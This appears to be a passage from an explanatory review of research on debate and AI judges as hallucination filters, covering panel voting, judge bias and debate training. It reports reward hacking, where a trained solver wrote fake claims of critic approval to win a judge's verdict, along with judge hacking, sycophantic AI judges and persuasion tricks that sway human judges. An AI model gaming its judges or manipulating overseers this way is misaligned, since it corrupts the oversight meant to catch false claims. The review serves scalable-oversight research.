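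Judges had more errors to correct when they were assigned beliefs, and debate significantly improved the accuracy of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Gemini 2.5 Pro's assigned belief was false, its accuracy rose from 3.5% to only 20.2%. Debate just made Claude Sonnet 4 more likely to follow its assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false.

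Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 4. The model's accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when its initial belief was true and rose from 11% to 21% when it was false. This is presumably because it heard only one side and was sometimes persuaded by it, whereas a judge that hears both sides can always find an argument for what it already believes.

These figures may be a poor measure of real beliefs. The prompt asked the judge to answer authentically from the assigned perspective, but to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. A judge that stuck to a false belief may only have been following the first instruction.

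### Votes and discussions

A filter can also combine several judges into a panel. Carro and colleagues grouped the human verdicts and took each group's majority vote. The majority favoured the true statement in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, the figure rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for people in any arrangement. Because they formed these groups from people who had already taken part, the result needs confirming with new judges.

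Discussion after the debate did not clearly improve accuracy. In groups of two to four people who discussed their verdicts for up to ten minutes, accuracy was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion. Other participants discussed the statements with two AI models, each arguing for one side. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% after the debate to 57.1% after the discussion, but this rise could be due to chance.

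The AI panels had three or seven judges with assigned beliefs. In half of the panels the majority held the false belief, so a majority vote would be right about half the time if no judge changed their mind. For panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy rose from 50.5% before the debate to 53.8% after it with majority voting, and from 52.5% to 55.3% with weighted voting, but neither gain was significant. Requiring the judges to agree on an answer lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. Accuracy fell most, from 92.6% to 81.9%, in panels where the majority held the true belief.

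Judges in the minority changed their answers during the discussion more often than judges in the majority. When the panel did not have to agree, 25.1% of minority judges and 8.2% of majority judges switched. When it did have to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. Minority judges sometimes gave way even when they were right. In three-judge panels made up of copies of one model, judges given the true belief abandoned a correct minority view 25.8% of the time, while judges given the false belief abandoned a wrong one 17.7% of the time.

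Panels that mixed different models did better. With seven judges, only 11.1% of correct minority judges switched to the majority's answer, compared with 27.8% of wrong ones. Discussion raised the accuracy of these mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The mixed panels also gave each judge a different demographic persona, so the mix of models may not fully explain the difference. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven did not significantly change the final accuracy of any kind of panel.

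PROClaim, the courtroom system that judged the heart-damage claim, has three different models vote without discussing the case first. This avoids the pressure to agree, which did the most harm here. But Carro and colleagues did not test voting by panels of different models, so their results are not direct evidence about PROClaim's design.

### When both answers are wrong

In all these experiments, one of the two debaters was right. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported on debates in which models wrote and defended their own answers to programming problems and grid puzzles, so both could be wrong. The judge, a weaker model from the same family, could accept or reject each answer separately. In other versions, one model proposed an answer and another criticised it.

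Debate produced less accurate verdicts than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, equally accurate verdicts in four and more accurate verdicts in one. In that one condition, the debaters wrote four versions of each speech and used the highest-scoring one. In nearly every condition, the judge was at least as accurate after seeing only the answers as after hearing a debate. Seeing a stronger model's answer helped the judge, but hearing the debate added no measurable accuracy.

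One condition helps to explain this. GPT-5-mini wrote two answers to each programming problem, and GPT-5-nano judged them. GPT-5-nano accepted 30% of the wrong answers when it saw only the answers, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. When both answers were wrong, its verdict was correct 62% of the time after consultancy but only 11% after debate.

Debate changed 21% of the verdicts the judge would have given on the answers alone, and 76% of those changes made the verdict worse. Consultancy changed only 4.6% of verdicts. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident speakers answering each other's objections and concluded that at least one of them must be right.

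The debates also often exposed mistakes in the programming problems. Of the original 1,140 problems, 171 had broken tests and 208 had ambiguous instructions. Repairing the collection raised the judges' measured accuracy by 20 to 25 points, which means many of the judges' apparent errors were errors in the answer key.

This problem affects a filter less when the judge only has to keep or strike a claim, because one of those choices must be right. It returns when advocates offer rival answers, which can both be wrong. In the earlier example from *That '70s Show*, both advocates began with a wrong answer, so a judge who had to pick a winner after the first round would have picked a wrong answer.

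### A critic who knows better than the judge

The same team got better results after changing the models and tasks. In their May 2026 paper, Elasky and colleagues used a critic that could agree or disagree with a proposed answer, and a weaker judge that then decided whether the answer was correct. They tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from example grids. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June update by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, added mathematics.

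The table gives the judges' macro-F1 scores, which weight performance on correct and incorrect answers equally. In the "answer only" column, the judge sees the problem and the proposed answer but no arguments, so this column is the closest in the table to direct judging.

| Task | Advocates / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
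| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

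Elasky and colleagues compare debate with consultancy and count five gains out of eight. The results are less favourable to debate when the comparison is with a judge that sees only the answer. The first three rows show large gains, and the larger Qwen pair gained about five points in mathematics. But the gpt-oss judge scored 74.6 after a mathematics debate and 75.0 when it saw only the answer. Debate beat consultancy there because the consultant's arguments had made the judge less accurate, often by persuading it to accept wrong answers.

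Where debate helped in the May experiments, it mostly led the judge to accept fewer wrong answers. False acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points compared with consultancy, while false rejections stayed about the same. The critic gave the judge something specific to look at, such as an input that made a program fail.

Extra computation does not seem to explain the gain. For the larger Qwen judge on the programming problems, debate's advantage was about the same over two consultants, the second replacing the critic, as over one. Simpler instructions to the judge, however, reduced the same pair's gain over consultancy from 14.0 points to 7.3.

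The May experiments succeeded where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues measured this by comparing the critic's own verdicts on the answers with those of a judge who saw only the answers. On programming, neither critic could help its judge much, because the gpt-oss critic did slightly worse than its judge and the smaller Qwen critic did only 0.7 points better.

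A debate may not make the judge more accurate even if the advocate is better at solving problems. The gpt-oss advocate solved 67.7% of the programming problems and its judge only 59.0%, yet the critic was no better than the judge at spotting a wrong answer. Every model in these tests was better at checking answers than at producing them, but that does not make a model better than the judge at checking.

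Elasky and colleagues add that the judge must check what the critic tells it. They reviewed a sample of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the three successful pairings, it had done so in 78–100% of the verdicts. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67–82% of cases without a critic but in only 16–31% with one, when it tended to summarise the critic's objection as if it were testimony.

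Even the successful judges seem to have mostly followed the critic. Their scores after a debate were within three points of the critic's. In the June update, the judge in the larger Qwen pair had a recall (roughly, the share of cases it classified correctly) of 87.5% when the critic was right, but only 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop is there because the questions on which the critic fails are probably harder. But Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping".

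If that is so, a filter could use the critic's verdict and do without the judge. A separate judge is meant to guard against a stronger model that is wrong or dishonest, but these judges did badly when the critic was wrong. The critic and the judge also came from the same model family in every pairing, so they may have tended to miss the same errors. A judge from another family might catch more of the critic's mistakes, or might understand its arguments less well.

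Rebuttals rarely changed the judge's verdict. In the three successful pairings from the May paper, the verdict was the same after a full debate as after a single critique in 94–99% of cases. For a filter that only needs a verdict, an answer and one independent critique take less compute than a full debate and work about as well. Longer debates might still be useful for training the advocates.

Julian Michael, who led the 2023 experiment with human debaters, raised two objections to this work. One was that a critic who is free to agree is not an opponent, so the method amounts to a more elaborate grader. Elasky and colleagues accept that their debate is not adversarial. Their results therefore cannot show whether an honest advocate would beat one trying to mislead the judge, which the 2018 proposal depends on.

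Michael also objected to the scoring. If half the answers are correct, a judge that guesses at random gets a macro-F1 of 50 if it accepts half of them, but about 40 if it accepts 90%. Consultancy makes judges more inclined to agree, so debate could score higher even if it doesn't make them better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

For the larger Qwen pair on programming, Elasky and colleagues calculated that this effect would account for about one point of a 14-point gap. The gains are also real in plain accuracy, though small in mathematics. Debate beat consultancy by about 11 points in each of the logic tests, 7.6 points for the larger Qwen pair in programming, and 5.0 and 2.5 points for the two successful pairs in mathematics.

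### How far apart the advocates and the judge should be

A stronger debater can offer the judge more, but is also harder to check. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) ran debates between models of varying ability over TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. More capable judges did better, while the debaters' success stayed flat as their ability rose. Engels and colleagues see this as promising, because it suggests that a capable judge could cope with very persuasive debaters. They also note that a flat trend is expected when the debaters oppose each other. The result is weak evidence of what would happen if only the dishonest debater became more persuasive.

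Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may help when the gap in ability between judge and debaters is neither too small nor too large. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to Claude Opus 4.5 to learn from it, and the small open models too weak to evaluate its arguments. But people did benefit, though their gap with the debaters was presumably the largest, so the idea is hard to apply across humans and AI models. Carro and colleagues treat it as tentative because they did not vary the gap directly.

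The kind of advantage an advocate has over the judge probably matters more. An advocate has something specific to contribute if it has read a document the judge has not, or can recognise wrong answers the judge would accept. An advocate that only scores higher on general benchmarks may just be better at arguing for either side, true or false.

### Which case a hallucination filter resembles

The results can be sorted by who judges, what evidence the judge sees, and what advantage the advocates have.

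| Judge | What the judge sees | Advocates' advantage | Effect of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues, Khan and colleagues) | Arguments and quotations, not the full passage | Have read the passage | More accurate |
| AI models (Khan and colleagues) | Arguments and verified quotations | Have read the passage | Much more accurate |
| People (Carro and colleagues) | Arguments on an unfamiliar topic | Know more about the topic | More accurate, but still often wrong |
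| AI models (Carro and colleagues) | Arguments on facts they mostly know | Higher general ability | Mixed, with losses for small models |
| AI models (Kenton and colleagues) | The whole question | Higher general ability, in most tests | No consistent gain over direct judging |
| AI models (Elasky and colleagues) | The problem and the answer | Critic better at spotting errors | More accurate |
| AI models (Elasky and colleagues) | The problem and the answer | Critic no better than the judge | No gain |

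In all of these experiments, the judges read whole transcripts and the advocates could argue more or less as they liked. The theorems rely on stricter protocols, in which the judge rules on one small step. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) also studies this free-form kind of debate.

In a hallucination filter, the AI judge usually reads the same retrieved documents as the advocates and is about as capable as they are, or runs on the same model. In Ji's panel, every agent was GPT-5.5. In PROClaim, the judges read the evidence that the advocates had found, and their models were not obviously weaker than the advocates'. Debate has the least support in these experiments when the judge has the same documents and similar ability. Consistent with this, GPT-5-mini, one of PROClaim's advocates, did at least as well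 as the full trial when it judged the same claims by itself.

The designer can change who judges and what the prosecutor can consult. If a claim rests on a 400-page inquiry report that is too long for the judge to read, a prosecutor that has searched the report is in much the same position as a debater who can read a passage hidden from the judge, provided something verifies the prosecutor's quotations. A prosecutor with a case-law database has a similar advantage over a judge without one. A person reviewing claims outside their field resembles the human judges who gained from debate, although those judges were still wrong about 42% of the time.

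A designer can also test fairly easily whether a critic is likely to help before building the rest of the trial. The designer takes a few hundred claims already known to be true or false and asks the prosecutor's model and the judge's model to rule on each one separately. The prosecutor should not be assigned a side for this test, because it would object to every claim if it were. If the prosecutor is no more accurate than the judge, Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that adding it will not improve the verdicts. If it is more accurate, the designer can compare the judge's rulings with and without one critique from the prosecutor, and should also check whether the prosecutor's own verdicts were more accurate than either set of rulings.

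## How persuasive but wrong arguments win, and whether panels help

An advocate that knows more than the judge still has to convince it, and judges are not always convinced by the truth. Suppose a judge favours arguments that contain exact figures. This helps an honest advocate that quotes figures from a source, but it also helps a dishonest one that brings in irrelevant figures. Any feature that persuades the judge without depending on the truth can help a false claim as easily as a true one.

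Carro and colleagues use the term "judge hacking", taken from a 2026 paper by Konstantinos Voudouris and others, for when an advocate wins by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. For example, if the judge always underrates short arguments, an advocate can write longer ones. Random errors are much less useful to an advocate. If the judge misreads one argument in twenty at random, neither advocate can plan for it, and over many claims the mistakes hurt both sides about equally.

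In a debate, the opponent is supposed to expose such tricks, but this works only if the judge understands the objection and gives it more weight than the trick.

### Four manipulations in a detective story

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much persuasive techniques sway human judges, using four short detective stories with known solutions. In one, a high school's star quarterback vanishes the day before a big game because his mother has locked him in the TV room. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had found most suspicious. Each debater set out the facts, argued its case and gave a rebuttal. The debaters could interpret the evidence but not invent any, and the judges had not read the story.

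Each story had one plain debate and 16 versions in which one side used a manipulation, making 68 debates in all. The 369 participants each judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit. The table shows how many percentage points each manipulation shifted their choices towards the side that used it.

| Manipulation | What the debater did | Shift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Rearranged facts it had already introduced, to exploit the weight people give to what they hear first | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
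| Verbosity | Argued at greater length and added a reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Fallacies | Used faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Used technical or legal-sounding language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| All four together | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The combined effect of the four manipulations is statistically significant, but none is significant alone, because at most about 80 people judged each one. There is no sign that any one works better than the others. The 8.6 points are an average difference from a plain debate, so moving the manipulation from one side to the other changes the judges' choices by about 17 points.

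The effect may be larger than an advocate would get from a first attempt, because Liu and colleagues selected the manipulated debates for their effect on AI models. They showed each debate to six models, kept it only if at least one moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and rewrote the debates that failed. Training an advocate to win similarly selects the arguments that move a judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) treats judge hacking as the default result of such training unless developers restrict the debaters.

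A more serious limitation is that the opponent never answered the manipulation. Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulated side's argument and rebuttal and kept the other side's speeches from the plain debate, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or translate the jargon. Such replies are the main protection debate is supposed to offer. The experiment measures how people respond to tricks that nobody exposes, and a live opponent might reduce the effect. The verbosity result has another problem, since the longer version contained an extra reason, and a judge who gives weight to that reason is not necessarily biased.

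Few judges noticed the manipulation. After giving their verdicts, 30% of those who had read a manipulated debate correctly said which side was biased, and 11% identified the type of bias. Those who identified the biased side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Recognising the manipulation may have made them discount it. But they were asked about bias after the verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it.

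Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Every version of a story used the same order, and only two stories used each order, so differences between the stories may explain some of the gap. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, which used an AI judge, the second speaker usually had the advantage, so it is hard to predict which advocate the speaking order will favour.

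The two figures also imply that judges named the culprit only about 52% of the time overall, close to chance, although the innocent suspect was a deliberately difficult alternative. Participants who explained their verdict mainly by citing physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who gave explanations. This is only a correlation, but it fits the practice of making advocates quote the exact passage behind a disputed point. Liu and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, giving judges a checklist that covers the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments, as some researchers have proposed for courts.

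### When the judge already trusts the answer

People who review an AI system's claims often trust the system from the start, which gives the defence an advantage before anyone has argued. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied this with 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom. Each participant answered 48 two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the invented language Lojban. They read GPT-4's answer to each question and could check it online. Half also received guidance from GPT-4 on what to look up to test its answer.

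The guidance gave no overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues connect this with confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. People who search for whether a legal rule exists will often find something that looks like support, especially if they are not lawyers.

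A smaller experiment came closer to debate. 192 people answered difficult questions after talking to GPT-3.5, and half of them also read a short argument for each of the two possible answers. People who only talked to GPT-3.5 were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than GPT-3.5 alone (75%). Those who also read the two arguments were right 73% of the time. Reading both arguments may have prevented some of the loss in accuracy, but people still did no better than the model alone. Both models are now old, and Recchia and colleagues did not test debates with several turns.

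Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a chatbot had beaten both the chatbot and people working alone. On factual questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with the wrong one. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations. But the researchers suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the chatbot's. That strategy can beat either partner alone because the person corrects the chatbot on familiar subjects, but it doesn't catch the chatbot's errors on unfamiliar ones, where a filter most needs its judge.

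Asking judges whether an argument influenced them may not help much. In a study reported in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026), 86% of participants followed advice from the AI model Claude, but only a small fraction acknowledged that it had influenced their decision.

### AI judges and the better advocate

An AI judge's verdict can depend heavily on which model wrote the arguments. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) took 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for both sides of each case. Suttle and Lillis then gave pairs of opposing arguments, each pair written by two different models, to 20 AI judges, some of which were the same model with different reasoning settings.

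The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so if only the merits of the cases had mattered, each advocate would have won about half the time. Instead, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of cases on average, depending on the judge. When the most and least persuasive advocates met, the stronger one won between 63% and just over 90% of cases.

These cases have no agreed right answer, and the better advocate may win by making a sounder legal argument, so its win is not necessarily a mistake. Suttle and Lillis tested this by having copies of the same model argue against each other and giving only one of them a summary of the arguments from the real case. That copy won more often in all eight comparisons, although only one difference was significant on its own. The content of the arguments therefore mattered to some extent.

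The AI judges also seem to have responded to features that people did not value. They consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, but neither of two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. The graduates are not a reliable standard either, because they agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs of arguments, and they would have agreed on about 90 by chance.

Reversing the order of the two sides gives a clearer test, because the order shouldn't affect who wins. It changed 11% of verdicts from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 58% from GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, on its lowest reasoning setting. A filter can run each trial in both orders and treat a claim as undecided if the verdict changes. This requires twice as much judging.

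GPT-5-nano on that setting also appeared to be the judge least affected by the quality of the advocates, though this was probably not a strength. When Suttle and Lillis gave it only an argument against its original verdict, it changed that verdict 82% of the time. With an argument on each side, it seems to have been unable to distinguish the better one, so its verdicts were closer to random. A judge therefore can't be chosen reliably by how little the quality of the advocates affects it.

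Claude Sonnet 4.5, on its higher reasoning setting, changed its verdict in 11% of cases when it read the facts with an argument for the other side. It did so in 55% of cases when the prompt also included its own earlier verdict and presented the argument as the user's reply. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. A filter should therefore avoid showing a judge its provisional ruling and then letting only one advocate challenge it.

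Adding a critic can make these problems worse. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied a kind of debate that had a judge and a critic but no opposing advocates. The judge compared two chatbot answers, the critic objected to its verdict, and the judge could then revise it. The critic's prompt encouraged it to disagree. They made changes that should not affect the verdict, such as swapping the order of the answers or adding a note that most people preferred one of them.

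One judge, a 32-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, gave the same verdict after the order changed 77.2% of the time when it worked alone. This fell to 69.6% after one round with a critic running on the same model, and to 59.4% with the larger DeepSeek-V3 as critic. Verdicts also became more sensitive to the note about popularity and to the length of an answer. Later rounds made little difference.

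Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias. But their measure counts every change of verdict, so a critic that made the judge less stable without making it more biased would produce the same result. In either case, a filter whose verdicts depend on the order of the answers is unreliable.

It worked better to have several models judge separately and a further model, the meta-judge, read their verdicts. Bias was about the same as with a single judge when the meta-judge picked one of the verdicts, but lower when it used them to write its own.

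### The arithmetic of a panel

A panel can be more accurate than its members if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each have a probability p of being right about a claim, independently of one another. The majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three judges make errors independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority stays at 70%, and the two extra judges only add to the cost. Voting lowers accuracy when independent judges are each more likely to be wrong than right. On a misleading claim where each has a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right 35.2% of the time.

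The voting rule also affects which kind of error remains. In an invented example, a judge reviews 1,000 claims, 100 of them false, and strikes out 80% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. Three such judges, making independent errors, would produce the following results.

| Who must vote to strike out a claim | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| A single judge, no panel | 20 | 90 |
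| At least two of three judges | 10 | 25 |
| Any one of three judges | 1 | 244 |
| All three judges | 49 | 1 |

A majority vote reduces both kinds of error. The other two rules nearly eliminate one kind but greatly increase the other. That trade-off may suit a court filing or a summary of a patient's notes. If the judges all made identical errors, every row would match the first.

The reliability of a unanimous vote also depends on the judges' independence. Three independent judges who are each right 70% of the time agree on 37% of claims, and when they agree they are right 93% of the time. If they share all their errors, they always agree but are right only 70% of the time. On the misleading claims, where each judge has only a 40% chance of being right, a unanimous verdict from three independent judges is wrong 77% of the time.

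### How different the judges really are

Most panels fall somewhere between independence and identical errors. *SLMJury* describes this with a formula for how much the share of judges who are wrong varies from case to case:

variance = ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

Here K is the number of judges, ε is each judge's error rate, and ρ is the correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. A lower variance means that individual mistakes cancel out more. With ρ = 0, three judges reduce the variance to a third of a single judge's. With ρ = 0.5, they reduce it only to two-thirds, which makes them equivalent to 1.5 independent judges. At that correlation, a panel of any size is never equivalent to more than two independent judges.

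The same work tested small models that had to decide whether an answer was correct. The best single judge, Microsoft's Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. The work also tested all ten three-judge panels that could be drawn from the top five judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, a gain of 0.06 percentage points for three times as many model calls. The best judges shared most of their mistakes, and two of the three judges in the best panel came from the Phi family.

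*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) got much better results by using models from different families. One model wrote several answers to each question, and the method chose among them based on agreement among the other models. When DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the answers, this method chose better on all seven benchmarks than a single model acting as checker. But agreement could not remove errors that the models shared, which set a floor on the error rate. The researchers predicted this floor to within 0.9 percentage points on average by measuring how often the models made the same mistakes.

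The two results are compatible because choosing among several answers is a different task from ruling on one, and because the gains came from models whose errors were less alike. Knowing which companies made the models is at best a rough guide to how alike their errors are. In Suttle and Lillis' experiment, four Qwen judges tended to favour the side that made more arguments, while two versions of Gemini 3 Pro tended to favour the side that made fewer. A panel containing both might cancel out these preferences. But the judges agreed that GPT-4o was the least persuasive advocate, and a majority vote would preserve any such shared preference.

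A designer can measure the overlap directly. Suppose two judges each get 30% of a test set wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 9% of the claims. If both are in fact wrong on 24%, the correlation is

ρ = (0.24 − 0.09) / (0.30 × 0.70) ≈ 0.71

Three judges with this correlation are worth about 1.2 independent ones. The test should use transcripts from the advocates that the filter will use, because two judges may make different mistakes when they read claims alone but accept the same wrong argument.

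Panels have a mixed record. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, weighting each vote by the judge's confidence significantly improved human judges' accuracy, but no panel arrangement significantly improved AI judges' accuracy. PROClaim's three different models help only to the extent that they make different errors.

### Advocates who look for shared blind spots

The calculations so far assume that the panel meets misleading cases by chance, but advocates in a debate can look for them. In the Cambridge talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) of UK AISI argues that debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots, and proposes juries of human judges as a partial remedy. Juries help when their members' errors are fairly unrelated, but when the members share a bias, combining their verdicts can amplify it.

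An invented example shows how the same panel can go from helpful to harmful. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time in ordinary debates and 40% of the time in misleading ones, and that the judges' errors are independent within each kind of debate. The table shows how the percentage of correct verdicts changes as the share of misleading debates grows.

| Share of debates that are misleading | One judge | Three judges | Eleven judges |
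|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 89.6% | 98.8% |
| A quarter | 70.0% | 76.0% | 80.3% |
| Half | 60.0% | 62.4% | 61.7% |
| Three-quarters | 50.0% | 48.8% | 43.2% |

If a quarter of debates are misleading, each judge is right 70% of the time overall, as in the earlier calculation. But a panel of three is right only 76.0% of the time, compared with 78.4% if the judges were fully independent, and a panel of eleven is right 80.3% of the time, compared with 92.2%. If three-quarters of debates are misleading, one judge is right more often than a panel of eleven. A designer who tested the panel only on ordinary debates would not see these effects.

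An advocate in a hallucination filter cannot choose the claim, but it can influence which point decides the verdict. For instance, if the judges reason badly about probability, the agent defending a false medical claim whose source is missing can shift the argument to statistics. A good prosecutor can try to return to the missing source, but the judges have to recognise why the source matters more than the statistics.

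UK AISI has proposed a protocol that lets the prosecutor overrule some human answers. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. The prosecutor chooses a rule that picks out the questions on which it distrusts human judgment, up to a fraction ε of all questions. If the debate reaches one of them, the prosecutor may replace the human answer with any answer. If both advocates have unlimited computing power, the defence can win if and only if it has an argument that survives any set of errors of that size.

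In a filter, this would favour claims with several kinds of support. Suppose a true statement about a drug rests only on how experts interpret one unusual type of trial. The prosecutor could use its allowance to reverse the experts' answers about such trials and get the statement struck out. If laboratory evidence also supported the statement, the prosecutor would have to overrule answers about that evidence too, and its allowance might not be large enough. A filter that protects against shared human errors in this way would therefore also reject some true statements.

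A commenter on the proposal raised a more extreme version of this problem, in which the prosecutor chooses its rule after seeing the question. The answers that matter to that question may then be such a tiny fraction of all possible answers that the prosecutor can rewrite every one of them. The defence could then win only by proving its case without relying on human judgment.

The protocol also needs a definition of "all questions". People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally encounter, while trained debaters steer half their debates to questions in that 1%. The judges would then be wrong about half the time, even though the 1% estimate was accurate. Developers can record the questions that debaters reach and measure ε on those. But they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of these questions correctly, and the questions may be very unlike the ones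 people are used to.

It is also unclear how to set ε without an answer key. One suggestion in the discussion of the proposal is to have teams of experts spend much longer on a sample of the questions and compare their answers with the ordinary judges'. Another is to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly. The second method would set ε by what keeps the system useful, and that value may be too low to cover the judges' real error rate.

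## What happens when the advocates are trained to win

Most of the advocates described so far were only given a prompt telling them what to argue. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so an advocate that happens on a trick that sways the judge does not carry it into the next case. Reinforcement learning changes the weights through repeated attempts at a task. Each attempt gets a score, called a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. If the reward is the judge's verdict, the model gets better at whatever wins verdicts.

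Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train models, and hoped that honesty would be the best way to win. The risk is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. Judge hacking is one form of it.

### One model in two roles

For *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. They knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed frozen. On its own, the judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems. The model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Training went as follows:

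1. As the solver, the model reasons in private, then writes a solution ending in a final answer.
2. The same model, now prompted as a critic, reads the problem and the solution, reasons in private and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads everything except the private reasoning and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes favour the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.
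5. The training system generates several versions of one turn, either the solution or the critique, and makes the versions with higher rewards more likely.

The critic acts as the prosecutor, and the solver acts as the defence but also writes the claim. For comparison, the researchers trained the solver without a critic, using rewards from a judge that was given only the solution. This is ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the "RLAIF" of the title. In another comparison, the solver's reward depended on whether its answer was correct.

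### Rising rewards and falling accuracy

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising, but its accuracy on new problems peaked and then fell. The solver had learned to write as if the judge or the critic had already approved its work. About 90% of solutions did this when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

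In one problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a pile, in order, over the course of a day, and a secretary always types the top one. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the question is how many orders are possible for typing the remaining letters after lunch. The solver answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 would arrive next and be typed first. The right answer is 704, since the secretary may already have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. The judge accepted the solver's solution, which included the line "The logic is sound. Bob can't find flaws," although no critic, called Bob in the prompts, had taken part.

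To measure how well the judge's verdicts tracked the truth, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient. If the judge accepts a right answers and b wrong ones, and rejects c right answers and d wrong ones, the coefficient is

(ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d)]

The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The judge in the earlier invented example, which kept 810 of 900 true claims and 20 of 100 false ones, scores 0.56. A judge that keeps every claim scores 0 by convention, even though its accuracy is slightly higher. The coefficient fell steadily during training without a critic, but with one it stayed stable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

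| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution only | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge also reads a critique | 74.7% | Held |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Levelled off |

Training on correct answers gives a rough ceiling, 4.7 points above training with the judge alone. Adding the critic gained 2.1 points. Using unrounded figures, the share of the gap that debate closed was

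(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

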